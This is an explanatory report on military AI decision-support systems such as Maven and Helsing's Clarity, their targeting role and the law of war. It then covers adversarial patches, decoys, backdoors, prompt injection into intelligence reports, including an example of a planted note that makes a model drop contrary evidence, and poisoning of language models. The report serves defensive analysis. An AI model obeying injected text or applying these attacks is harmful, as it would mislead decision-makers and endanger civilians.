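# Military decision-support AI: cyber security, reliability, traceability and human final authority

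## What military decision-support AI does

A military decision-support system is software that turns data into assessments or recommendations for a human decision-maker. Staffs use these systems to sort drone video, count vehicles, translate intercepted messages, propose targets and compare ways of striking them. They also use them for routine reporting. The US Marine Corps now files its routine situation reports through an application on the same platform that targeting staffs use, as Terrill reported in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026).

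Armies want this software mainly because they collect far more data than their people can review. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a commercial example. In 2022, the technology chief of the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's imagery.

A decision-support system only makes recommendations, and a person decides whether to attack. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Soldiers and lawyers describe the person's role in terms of a "loop". A human in the loop must approve each action. A human on the loop can only supervise and stop the system, as when a ship's gun fires at incoming missiles by itself while an operator watches, ready to switch it off. A human out of the loop has no part in the action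 after activation. In one reported case of the last kind, a Russian drone selected and struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, by itself in July 2026, killing three civilians. OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), which describes the case, is a machine-written summary of press coverage, so it deserves some caution.

US commanders place their own systems in the first group. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), wrote in a post, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026). Under this rule, known as human final authority, a person rather than a system makes the final decision to use force and is accountable for it.

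### An invented example: the vehicle near the bridge

In this invented example, a reconnaissance drone films a vehicle under some trees, 200 metres from a road bridge. An image classifier, a model that sorts pictures into categories learned from labelled examples, marks the vehicle as a rocket launcher with a confidence score of 0.88. Other software links the position to a radio intercept from the same district and a day-old message from a local source about military traffic over the bridge. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, condenses all this into a paragraph about a probable launcher preparing to cross the bridge. The vehicle appears on an officer's screen as a proposed target, with a suggested weapon beside it. The officer reads the paragraph, looks at a cropped image, and approves or rejects the proposal.

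By that point the software has classified the vehicle, linked reports to it, selected what the paragraph includes and omits, and chosen this vehicle over others to bring to the officer's attention.

### The stages of targeting, and where AI works in them

Military staffs call the sequence from detecting a target to assessing the result of an attack the "kill chain" (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *What is the kill chain*). Armies divide this sequence differently. In the version practised by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, soldiers found potential targets, identified and located them, filtered them down to the lawful ones, ranked them, assigned them to firing units and fired (Probasco, 2024, *Building the Tech Coalition*). Targets planned well in advance require more paperwork. Planners turn a database of targets into a war plan, and an operations staff turns the plan into orders for flying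 units, according to the US defence news outlet Defense One (2026).

The most detailed public attempt to place AI along such a chain is Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*. Airwars is a non-profit that records civilian harm in war. It built the project with a research institute critical of military AI, whose announcement, AI Now Institute's *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain with Airwars* (2026), dates from 28 July 2026. The project follows a fictional strike through six stages:

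1. Sensor and data. Algorithms scan satellite images for changes. Over a month they flag twelve sites, among them a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go.
2. Surveillance. Software logs every phone that enters a virtual boundary around the building. It intercepts a text message and translates it; the translation contains the words "launching soon". The analyst doesn't speak the dialect and the duty translator is away.
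3. Intelligence and identification. The system matches the phone to a man called Christo and rates him from 1 to 10 on his likelihood of belonging to the opposing army, using his calls, his social media contacts and camera footage. He scores seven, the threshold for membership. The analyst has three minutes to check the evidence, skips part of it and confirms.
4. Selection. Object recognition on a drone feed labels trucks, crates and "military-aged males", and the analyst recommends a strike before the trucks leave.
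5. Strike. Neural networks can help to steer the attacking drone.
6. Post-strike assessment. AI-supported software helps to estimate the damage.

So Airwars puts AI in all six stages. Another figure in circulation, four of six, comes from the headline of *Человек в контуре — только на бумаге* ("The human in the loop, only on paper"), a Russian-language article on the project (Antipov, 2026). The article's text attributes the count to a recent book on American military AI. In some operations described in the book, people took a direct part in two stages and partly supervised a third, while the other three ran automatically. "Four of six" therefore counts the stages that people did not fully control in some US operations, not in armies generally.

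The two counts are compatible, because software can be present at a stage where a person still decides. Neither shows how often a given army works this way. Airwars used a fictional story because the real platforms are secret. It says militaries use every technology in the story, including in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran, but it does not cite a documented strike that used all of them together.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, described the chain in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* as a series of algorithms, each with its own flaws, that feed into one another. In the bridge example, the classifier's label goes into the language model. If the "launcher" is really a crane lorry, the model's paragraph will still describe a launcher in fluent prose, and the intercept will seem to confirm it.

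### The Maven Smart System

The best-documented system in service comes from Project Maven, a team that the US deputy defence secretary, Bob Work, set up in 2017 to bring machine learning into military operations. He put a Marine colonel, Drew Cukor, in charge. Google supplied technology at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-integration company, became the main industry partner. The early product was computer vision models, which find and label objects in images and video. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) draws on a book by the reporter Katrina Manson to date Maven's first use in Iraq, Syria and Somalia to December 2017.

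The later and larger Maven Smart System is a single map-based platform that takes in the output of those vision models and much other data. CENTCOM's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has grown significantly since. The inputs include drone video, satellite and radar images, signals intelligence and written documents.

Vision models search the live video and put a yellow box around each potential target, and analysts can check and correct the labels. Language models answer questions in ordinary English, look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. Anthropic's Claude has served as the language model, though the Pentagon has since moved to drop the company. Once a user picks a detected target, an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, and the user can compare them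 by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike and watch its effect from the same interface. The Pentagon's digital and AI chief, Cameron Stanley, has said that this work used to take eight or nine separate systems.

Much of this description comes from Palantir's documents and from public demonstrations, which are better evidence of what the platform can do than of how a particular unit uses it. There is even less evidence on the quality of the targeting decisions. CSIS asserts that the system can speed them up without any loss of rigour, turning hours of work into seconds by Cooper's account. But its main figure, from Probasco, measures labour, not how often the targets were the right ones. In exercises, roughly 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 during the Iraq war.

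Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 on 22 September, after the war with Iran had increased demand, as Harper reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). Those figures roughly fit Palantir's claim that the user base doubles every six months. NATO also uses the system. Since 1 October 2026, every Marine Corps command, including the reserves, has been able to get accounts on any network it has authority to use. Terrill notes that the licence previously covered only certain commands and only the military's secret-level network. Users do not necessarily pick targets, and some of those Marines use the system to file situation reports.

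### German systems: Uranos KI and Clarity

European armies are at an earlier stage. Germany's Uranos KI (KI is German for AI) is a reconnaissance project, and public accounts of it cover only the start of the kill chain and differ on the software's inputs. Hall's *Surveillance AI for the Bundeswehr*, an early report based on anonymous sources, lists drones, satellites and radar stations, while Moise's *Germania testează 30 de sisteme AI* (2026) mentions drones and ground sensors. The software's output is a single near-real-time picture of an area, merged from these feeds.

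The German armed forces planned to buy eight complete systems from two manufacturers in parallel and give them first to the armoured brigade that Germany is building up in Lithuania, according to the trade-fair news service DSEI. osna.fm's *Germany Contracts Airbus, Helsing for AI-Powered Surveillance System* describes the competing contracts of the two manufacturers, Airbus and the Munich company Helsing. Neither source describes a system already in service.

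Helsing's newer product, Clarity, also covers later steps in the chain. Trams's *Deutsches Start-up bringt KI aufs Gefechtsfeld* describes specialised AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) that analyse satellite images, drone footage, radio signals and written reports to identify possible targets. Helsing requires a person to check the proposed targets and to authorise every hand-over to a weapon. German soldiers tried Clarity in November 2026, around an exercise in Lithuania, and HotNews.ro's *Armament testat în premieră de armata germană* adds that it can recommend actions as well as targets. Separately, the Bundeswehr is reviewing some 30 AI tools and hopes for a prototype in the second quarter of 2027. It has ruled out Maven for now, as Prothom Alo's *German military evaluating 30 AI tool for introduction from 2027* reports.

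### When a person approves what software has selected

The definitions separate decision support from autonomous weapons by who selects and who attacks, but a recommendation already contains most of a selection. In the bridge example, the software picks one vehicle out of everything the drone filmed that day, and the officer answers yes or no. The officer never sees the vehicles that the classifier passed over, and may have no way to compare the paragraph with the original intercept. If the officer approves nearly everything, the arrangement is close to an autonomous weapon with a short delay. The same software is decision support in the full sense when the officer has time, the raw data and a real readiness to refuse, so its label is a poor guide to how much the officer actually decides.

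In 2019, during the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven's vision software detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men. A third, Barakat, lost his right arm. He says they were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim of harm. Shabibi, who recounts the case, is clear that a person gave the order. But the commander had that decision to make only because the software had detected the vehicle.

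Accounts of the same product differ on whether it supports decisions or makes them. Buschhaus and Stenglin write in *Bundeswehr erkennt KI-Risiko* that Palantir's system can decide within seconds which of several hundred targets to attack. Defense One points out that Pentagon policy still requires humans to select all targets. Israel's Gospel and Lavender, which propose buildings and people as targets, have drawn the same dispute. According to Antipov, Sophia Goodfriend, a co-author of the Airwars project, argues that the phrase "human in the loop" often creates a false sense of control, because an operator may be present but unable to check the output or intervene.

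Some weapons also make it hard to separate decision support from autonomous weapons. *Unbemannte Systeme der Bundeswehr*, a Bundeswehr release reprinted by Städtische Allgemeine Zeitung, describes loitering munitions that the Bundeswehr has tested. These circle over an area until a data link assigns them a target and displays it to an operator, who can then commit the munition. According to the release, the AI-supported systems can act by themselves after that, which makes them harder to jam. Up to the operator's command, this is decision support. Whether the munition then becomes an autonomous weapon depends on whether it can switch to a different target on its own, which the release does not address.

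### Three duties that any attack must meet

The law of war places the same duties on the people who plan and decide on an attack, whatever tools they use and however those tools are classified. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets out these duties. The United States never ratified the treaty but accepts the core of these duties as customary law.

- Distinction: attack only fighters and military objectives, never civilians or civilian property. For the officer at the bridge, the question is whether the vehicle really is a launcher. The classifier's label is evidence on this point and no more than that.
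- Proportionality: do not attack if the civilian harm to be expected would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Here the officer has to weigh one launcher against whoever is on the road and, if the blast could bring down the bridge, against the people who depend on it. The score of 0.88 has no bearing on that.
- Precautions in attack: do what is feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that spare civilians, warn them where circumstances permit, and call the attack off if the target turns out to be wrong. The officer might ask for a second drone pass, or wait until a bus has crossed.

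The duty to verify a target covers the records behind it as well as the image on the screen. On 28 February 2026 a US strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, and killed at least 157 people, 120 of them schoolchildren, according to Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Defense One reported that the Pentagon's preliminary investigation found the building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base and had been fenced off from it sometime between 2013 and 2016. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, concludes that the apparent cause was faulty historical data and calls this a human error, though it adds that AI tools were almost certainly involved somewhere in preparing the strike. Opinio Juris considers it too narrow to ask only whether an AI system mistook a school for a military target,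 since such systems are one part of a larger targeting apparatus. The two sources assign the blame differently, but both point to the data already on file. A vision model can label a building correctly without correcting a record that is ten years out of date. In the bridge example, the officer would have to ask about the day-old message as well as the picture.

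## Attacks on image and sensor recognition, and the defences

In the bridge example, an opponent who can change the classifier's output can cause a crane lorry to be labelled as a launcher, or hide a real launcher. The officer may catch the false launcher by looking at the picture, but can't catch a real one that isn't shown on the screen.

### From pixels or radar echoes to a label

A digital picture is a grid of numbers. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels holds 196,608 of them, because each pixel has a value for red, green and blue. A recognition model multiplies these numbers by weights, adds up the results and repeats the process through many layers. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the outputs match the labels people gave to example images. The early layers usually come to respond to edges and blobs of colour, and later ones to larger parts such as wheels. The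 last layer produces one number per category, and a final step rescales these numbers to add up to 1. The bridge classifier's 0.88 is one of these rescaled numbers, and it shows how strongly the model favours "launcher" over its other categories, which is different from an 88% chance that a launcher is there.

An object detector also has to locate objects. YOLOv3, a widely used detector, proposes many boxes across the picture and gives each an "objectness" score, its estimate of how likely the box is to contain any object. The software then discards boxes that score below a threshold, such as 0.5. An attacker can therefore hide a vehicle by pushing the scores of the boxes around it below the threshold, without making the model mistake it for something else.

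Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) works at night and through cloud. A moving aircraft or satellite sends out pulses, and a computer combines the echoes into an image. Surfaces that reflect the pulse straight back, such as metal plates meeting at a right angle, look bright. A model learns to recognise vehicles in these images as it does in photographs, but a vehicle's pattern of bright points changes greatly with the angle of view.

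### Why a small change can alter the label

An evasion attack changes what a model receives in use so that it errs, without touching the model itself. As a formula, the attacker's problem is:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the image, y is the correct label and f is the model. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. The attacker chooses δ, the change to the image, and ε is the maximum size of that change. If ε limits how much each pixel value can change, the result is faint noise over the whole image. If ε limits how many pixels can change, but not how much each one changes, the result is a patch.

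A much simplified model shows why faint noise can fool an image classifier. Suppose the model has a single layer, two categories and weights of about 0.001, and that pixel values run from 0 to 1. The attacker shifts each of the 196,608 values by 0.02, about five steps on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, in the direction that counts against "launcher". Each shift changes the weighted sum by only 0.00002, but together they change it by about 3.9, which lowers the model's confidence in "launcher" from 0.88 to 0.13. Random noise of the same strength would change the sum by only about 0.01, because the increases and decreases mostly cancel out.

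Real networks have many layers, but they often respond to small changes in the input much as this simple sum does, and anyone who has the weights can calculate the most damaging direction of change. A patch instead covers few pixels but can give them extreme values, so that a small area outweighs the features of the real vehicle.

### Altering the image file

The faint-noise attack requires access to the picture after the camera takes it and before the model processes it. The attacker also needs the model's weights or enough chances to query the model. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, regard such digital attacks mainly as a way to generate training examples for defenders, because the attacks require full access to the images.

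In war, an attacker would have to break into a drone's data link or a headquarters network to make subtle changes to an image. An intruder with that access could more easily delete the frame or replay yesterday's footage. Subtle changes have one advantage over these cruder methods: the image still looks normal to an analyst who checks it. The attack is therefore plausible mostly for an opponent who is already deep inside the system and wants to stay there.

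### Printed patches and camouflage

An attacker who can't reach the image file can still change the scene. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern, computed to disturb a particular model and placed on or beside an object. Du and colleagues ran one of the first outdoor tests of such patches against overhead imagery. They adapted YOLOv3 to detect cars from above, then used a program that repeatedly redrew a patch to lower the highest objectness score in each training image. The program avoided colours that a printer can't reproduce and varied the patch's size, angle and brightness, so that the patch would still work once printed and in different light.

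The team tested two patch designs. One was the size of a large poster and lay on the car's roof. The other consisted of three strips on the ground around the car, so that nobody had to touch the vehicle. The team filmed from the tenth floor of a building, at 40 metres, and from a drone at 60 metres. In their example pictures, the detector's score for a car in a side street was 0.914 without a patch and 0.288 with the strips around it. The scores for two cars in a car park fell from above 0.9 to 0.315 and 0.396 with patches on their roofs. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector would report none of the three cars when the patches were present.

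The averages over whole films vary more. Woo and Lee (2026) report them in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, in a table they credit to Du and colleagues, so the two papers amount to a single field test. In the side street, roof patches left between 20% and 34% of the original score, while the ground strips left 43% in one case and 75% in another. In the car park, roof patches left 21%, 51% or 75%, depending on the car and the light. A car that normally scores 0.9 would score about 0.18 under the most effective attack and about 0.67 under the least effective, where the detector would still find it.

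Woo and Lee also report a digital test that used software to paste patches into pictures of the side street. They measured mean average precision, a standard score for how completely and accurately a detector finds objects. The detector scored 56.2% without patches. As a control, they tried random patterns of the same size and in the same position as the patches.

| Position of the patch | Optimised pattern | Random pattern |
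|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 6.0% | 20.0% |
| Three strips around the car | 7.5% | 27.3% |
| Two strips beside the car | 10.9% | 39.7% |

Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to the optimised patterns rather than the mere presence of a patch. Their roof figures only partly support this, since a random patch alone accounts for about 36 of the 50 points lost. Their other measure, the average fall in objectness, supports their explanation better, at 73% with the optimised roof patch and 29% with the random one.

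The digital test was also a poor predictor of which design would work outdoors. The strips around the car reduced objectness the most on the computer, by 86%, but the roof patch generally did better outdoors. Woo and Lee attribute this to the roof patch moving with the car and staying in view, while strips on the ground lose their effect when they are slightly misplaced, seen from a different angle or partly covered.

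Both papers assume that the attacker knows everything about the detector, including its weights. Du and colleagues consider this realistic if the model comes from open-source code or if the attacker can get a copy and reverse-engineer it. An army might get a copy from a crashed drone. Without one, it would have to compute the patch on another model and hope that it also works on the target. According to earlier research reviewed by Du and colleagues, attacks transfer well between some detectors and badly between others.

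Height is a further obstacle. Du and colleagues used cameras at most 60 metres up, though they present their results as a threat to satellite imagery. The sharpest satellite images sold commercially have pixels of around 30 centimetres. At that resolution, their roof patch would cover about a dozen pixels, too few to hold a detailed pattern.

These difficulties fit the findings of Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the US research institute RAND. They examined attacks that hide objects from Pentagon AI systems and found many infeasible to design and deploy, because they require too much knowledge and impractical means of delivery. They also point to tried and tested techniques that need no adversarial pattern. The results for random posters in Woo and Lee's test give this some support. If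 covering a vehicle with almost anything achieves much of the same effect, a unit that already carries camouflage nets has little reason to compute a special pattern.

### Decoys and false radar signals

A decoy requires no knowledge of the model. An inflatable launcher looks like a launcher, so a classifier that labels it as one is working as its designers intended. Decoys are the most plausible attack because armies were building dummy vehicles long before image recognition software existed. A human check is also less likely to stop a decoy than any other attack, because its makers design it to deceive people too. They can add a heater for thermal cameras or a radio that transmits like a real unit. The opponent wastes a weapon on the dummy, and if it stands near a village, the strike endangers the people who live there.

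Radar recognition can also be attacked. A corner reflector is a simple metal shape that returns a strong echo, and it can serve as a dummy or alter the echo pattern of a real vehicle. *SAIPAS* (2025) simulates an attack that alters the echo pattern, with reflectors arranged to stay effective as the radar's angle of view changes. Four reflectors achieved a fooling rate of 69.1% against AConvNet, a radar recognition network, when the attacker had full access to the model. Bright reflectors may stop a model from identifying the vehicle correctly, but they also make the spot stand out to an analyst, a practical drawback that the simulation result leaves out.

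Jamming uses radio signals instead of metal. Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, designed a patch for radar images that stays within an energy limit and corresponds to what an electronic jammer could produce. They claim "strong potential" for physical use, which falls short of a demonstration. The attacker would need a suitable jammer in the right place and a good model of the detector. Many armies already have jammers, but ordinary jamming that simply ruins the image would be much easier for them.

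### Poisoned training images and backdoors

Data poisoning takes place before the model enters service, when an attacker slips images into the training data. If the attack lowers the model's accuracy in general, ordinary testing is likely to reveal it. A backdoor is harder to find because the model misbehaves only when a chosen trigger is present.

In the classic backdoor attack, the attacker adds a small mark, called a trigger, to a modest fraction of the training images and gives those images a false label. The model learns to recognise launchers, but it also learns to label anything with the mark as, for example, a lorry. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain (2025)*, a survey, reports that this method achieves very high success rates while the model stays accurate on clean images. An acceptance test on clean images would therefore miss the backdoor. The trigger can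 also make an object disappear from an object detector's output.

A careful reviewer may notice a false label, such as a launcher labelled as a lorry. *DeBackdoor* (2025) describes "clean-label" attacks that evade this check by leaving the labels correct and altering only the images.

Triggers are another difficulty for the attacker. Many experiments add the trigger by editing the image file, which *CIS-BA* (2025) notes weakens their real-world relevance. Researchers have since shown that a physical object, in one case a T-shirt, can trigger a backdoor in a detector. But a physical trigger works on everything that carries it for as long as it stays in place. *FIGhost* (2025), a study of backdoors in traffic-sign recognition, points out that the attacker can't easily choose when the trigger takes effect and that someone has to return to remove it.

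To plant a backdoor, an attacker needs a way into the training data but doesn't need the finished model. Armies train on their own drone footage, which an outsider can't readily edit, but they also use commercial images, publicly available base models and labelling contractors. An opponent might even stage scenes where it expects to be filmed, then wait and hope that the footage enters the next round of training, without being able to check whether the backdoor took hold. A corrupt supplier or labeller is the more plausible route, and probably suits a state preparing years ahead better than a unit that needs to hide from recognition the next day.

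### Defences that make attacks harder

Adversarial training adds attacked examples to the training data. At each step, a program searches for the change that most increases the model's error, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered image. The model becomes more resistant to the kinds of change it trained on, but often less accurate on clean images. Training on faint noise gives it little protection against posters. Woo and Lee therefore recommend training with patches in realistic positions on and around vehicles, though they did not test any defence.

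Staffs can also compare independent sensors. A printed pattern that disturbs a colour camera may barely change the vehicle's heat signature and radar echo, so the attacker has to defeat several sensors at once. This works best if each sensor's data is assessed separately first, because a single corrupted feed can spoil the result when one model merges all the feeds before deciding. The sources must also be independent in origin. In the bridge example, the intercept and the day-old message would both seem to confirm the launcher if the enemy had placed a decoy there, sent matching radio traffic and spread a rumour. For video, Woo and Lee suggest a simpler check, which is to look for odd jumps from one frame to the next, since a patch that suppresses detection in single frames may still cause them.

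The main defences against poisoning are vetting and signing the dataset. Vetting means checking where images came from and whether their labels are right, though clean-label images can pass these checks. A digital signature lets users confirm that nobody has changed the dataset since a known person or organisation approved it. It can't show that the data were sound when they were approved. Testers can instead search the finished model for hidden triggers, but some attacks vary the trigger from image to image, and *DeBackdoor* notes that these evade detection methods that assume a single trigger.

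Other software looks for unusual inputs. It may flag an image that differs from the training data, or find a suspicious area and blank it out before the detector runs. Woo and Lee cite one method that removes patches without prior knowledge of the attack. They also cite a comparison of such defences, which found that how well a defence locates patches does not reliably predict whether the detector recovers the object. The task is harder on a battlefield, because camouflage nets, mud and burnt paint all look unusual. A filter strict enough to catch every patch could overwhelm analysts with false alarms.

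### Certified robustness

All of these defences can fail against an attack that their designers did not foresee. Certified robustness instead guarantees mathematically that no change below a stated size can alter the label. A well-known method is randomized smoothing. The software makes many copies of the image and adds random noise, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, to every value in each copy. The model classifies all the copies, and the software returns the most common label.

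Let p_A be the winning label's share of the votes and p_B the runner-up's share. (In practice, the software uses cautious statistical estimates of both.) The winner cannot change for any alteration smaller than the radius:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28.

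The formula comes from how far an alteration can shift the votes. An alteration of size r moves all the noisy copies by r/σ standard deviations. In the worst case, the winner's position on the bell curve falls by r/σ and the runner-up's rises by the same amount. The two positions are equal when r equals R. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

That is a very small allowance. If it is spread evenly over a 256 by 256 colour image with values from 0 to 1, each value can change by about 0.0014, less than half of one brightness step. Turning a single black pixel white is a change of 1.73. A patch 20 pixels square that shifts each value by 0.5 is a change of about 17, roughly 27 times the certified radius, so the guarantee doesn't apply to patches.

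The certificate also doesn't protect against decoys, for a different reason. It establishes that the label stays the same for all images close to the input image, without showing that the label is correct. The smoothed model could label a good dummy "launcher" with a valid certificate.

Researchers have developed separate certificates for patches. One approach classifies many copies of the image, each with most of it masked, so that a patch can spoil only some of the votes as long as it is no bigger than the defender assumed. Smoothing also takes a lot of computation, since each image may need hundreds or thousands of runs, and strong noise can obscure a vehicle only a few dozen pixels across.

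### What GARD delivered and why SABER followed

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) created the Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme to find broader defences, because existing ones protected only against specific attacks that their designers had defined in advance (DARPA, 2019). DARPA's *GARD* also describes attacks that need less and less knowledge of the target model. If that trend holds in the field, RAND's 2022 finding will become less reassuring.

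GARD's best-documented products are tools for testing defences. DARPA (2021) announced a public collection built around Armory, a virtual testbed in which researchers can run a defence against known attacks and vary the scenario. Armory uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a code library for machine learning security. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (March 2024) reported that DARPA had passed defensive technology from GARD to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. This transfer is not evidence that any fielded system has become harder to fool.

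DARPA began its next programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), in 2025 because little was known about the security of systems in the field. DARPA explained that earlier demonstrations had mostly taken place in laboratories, where researchers control the data and can inspect the model. DARPA's *SABER* acknowledges a "limited ability" to assess deployed systems, describes their operational security risks as "largely unknown", and says that nobody had practically demonstrated the attacks in operational settings. It is therefore unproven that the attacks work in war or that the systems would withstand them.

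SABER's approach is to use an AI red team, which plays the enemy and attacks the Pentagon's own systems. The team is to combine physical deception, attacks on models, hacking and electronic warfare, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How vulnerable is battlefield artificial intelligence (AI) to cyber and electronic warfare* (2025). The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told SIGNAL Media in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had concentrated too much on the model, when an enemy could also manipulate the surroundings, the sensors, the data links or the pipeline that feeds the model. He described a plan of about two years: four months of preparation, nine months of exercises with unmanned ground vehicles, a similar round with drones, and a final stage for writing up the lessons.

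The public record since then consists mainly of contracts. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported in February that BAE Systems had received $3.9 million. In May, Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million award for work on physical attacks, with field tests included. SABER appears to have published no test results by early October 2026.

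Those results, once published, will apply only partly to decision support. SABER tests self-driving vehicles and drones that could enter service within one to three years. It excludes language models, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). Its findings on cameras and detectors could apply to a platform like Maven, but they won't show what happens when a false detection reaches the software that summarises it and proposes a weapon.

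## Attacks on language models and agents, and the defences

SABER excludes language models, but in the bridge example the officer starts with a paragraph that a language model wrote. An opponent who can influence that paragraph could mislead the officer without fooling a camera.

### From summaries to agents

The simplest job for a language model on a military staff is to condense a night's reports into one page. Staffs also use models to answer questions about stored documents. A search program picks out passages that seem relevant and the model writes an answer from them, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. In June 2026 the Pentagon moved the policy search of GAMECHANGER, its tool for finding defence documents, to its general AI platform, GenAI.mil. According to CDAO, the Pentagon's digital and AI office, GAMECHANGER often cut research time from months to hours. Models can also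 draft courses of action, the alternative plans from which a commander chooses. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) reports that governments are increasingly considering models for this work.

An agent is a language model that can call tools, such as a database search, a mapping program or an email account. Surrounding software runs each tool call the model writes, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again, until the task ends. The model therefore takes in outside text at every turn, and its output can change records or send messages before anyone has read it. Stanley wrote in *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that GenAI.mil had more than 1.2 million users and over 60,000 agents by May 2026. His examples are office work, such as searching the US Code or giving guidance on the law of armed conflict.

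On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, announced AI agents for work much closer to a strike. The department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn their findings into options for commanders "within seconds". The project builds on work by Palantir and by Lumbra, a company that makes software for coordinating agents. The agents will first be used for military decision-making and predictive targeting, with people supervising, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*.

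In its announcement, the department states that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. On the same day, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV disclosed that revised US targeting doctrine warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight. The department promises rigorous testing but doesn't mention planted text. Agents that continuously scan these systems will also read any text an enemy manages to place in them, without a person first choosing the documents.

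### Why models confuse instructions with data

A well-built database program keeps commands separate from data, so if someone types "delete all records" into a name field, it stores the words as a name. A language model instead receives the developer's rules, the officer's question and the retrieved reports as one long sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words). Markers show where each part begins, and developers train the model to give priority to the instructions, but this is a learned tendency that no rule in the software enforces.

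Prompt injection exploits this weakness. The attacker hides text in material the model reads, and the model treats that text as an instruction. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) distinguishes direct injection, in which the attacker enters the text into the model, from indirect injection, in which the attacker places it in a web page, email or record that the model reads later. An enemy outside the headquarters would normally have to use indirect injection. In an agent, the injected text can influence which tool the model picks, what values it passes to the tool and how it interprets the result.

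The planted text need not look like a command. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) tested two filters from Meta on 8,400 professional-looking emails. The emails came in two versions that differed by one clause, which asserted authority in one version. The filters scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Developers had trained the filters to spot phrases like "ignore all instructions", and the emails contained no such phrases.

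Filtering is even harder with military reports because genuine ones are full of instructions. A filter that removed every instruction would also remove a brigade's order to stop using a road, which belongs in the summary.

### How one planted report could distort the bridge paragraph

If the enemy controls the local source in the bridge example and wrote the day-old message about military traffic, the message could be a lie that the model would repeat, as a human analyst might. This kind of ordinary deception does not require prompt injection.

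An injected instruction can also change how the model treats other reports. The message might contain a sentence, worded like a routine staff note, saying that earlier reports about the bridge are out of date. If the model follows it, the model leaves out an earlier report from a patrol that saw a crane lorry repairing the bridge. The paragraph then cites the image, the intercept and the local source, which all point to a launcher. Nothing on the officer's screen contradicts them, and each sentence may accurately restate a document.

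An agent can add to the distortion before the officer sees anything. Because the planted note made the matter look settled, it might skip a search for engineers working near the bridge and ask for a ranking of weapons instead of a second drone pass. The model reads the results of each step before the next, so an early error affects later steps. The enemy could also do the reverse and have a real launcher dismissed as a crane lorry.

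A model can be restricted to a fixed list of options, such as "strike", "observe" or "discard", as a defence against injection, but *Decision Hijacking* (2026) concludes that this doesn't by itself establish resistance. The paper tested Jev, a decision model that can only select from predefined options and can't write text. Injected content shifted the probabilities of Jev's options but did not cause widespread confirmed hijacking. Small shifts could still matter to a targeting staff, because they can reorder a long list of proposals.

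### Poisoned document stores and the 250-document study

A planted message in one day's reports affects the summaries that draw on it, but a planted file in a document store can do damage for much longer. The search program may retrieve the file whenever someone asks about its subject, until staff find and delete it. Stores that take in foreign news, captured papers or reports from partners are the most exposed.

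Poisoned training data is harder to undo because its effects are in the model's weights. A ministry that buys a commercial model probably can't inspect the web text used to train it. Earlier experiments assumed an attacker controls a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1%, which would be an impractical amount for a large model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the share or the number of poisoned documents matters. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

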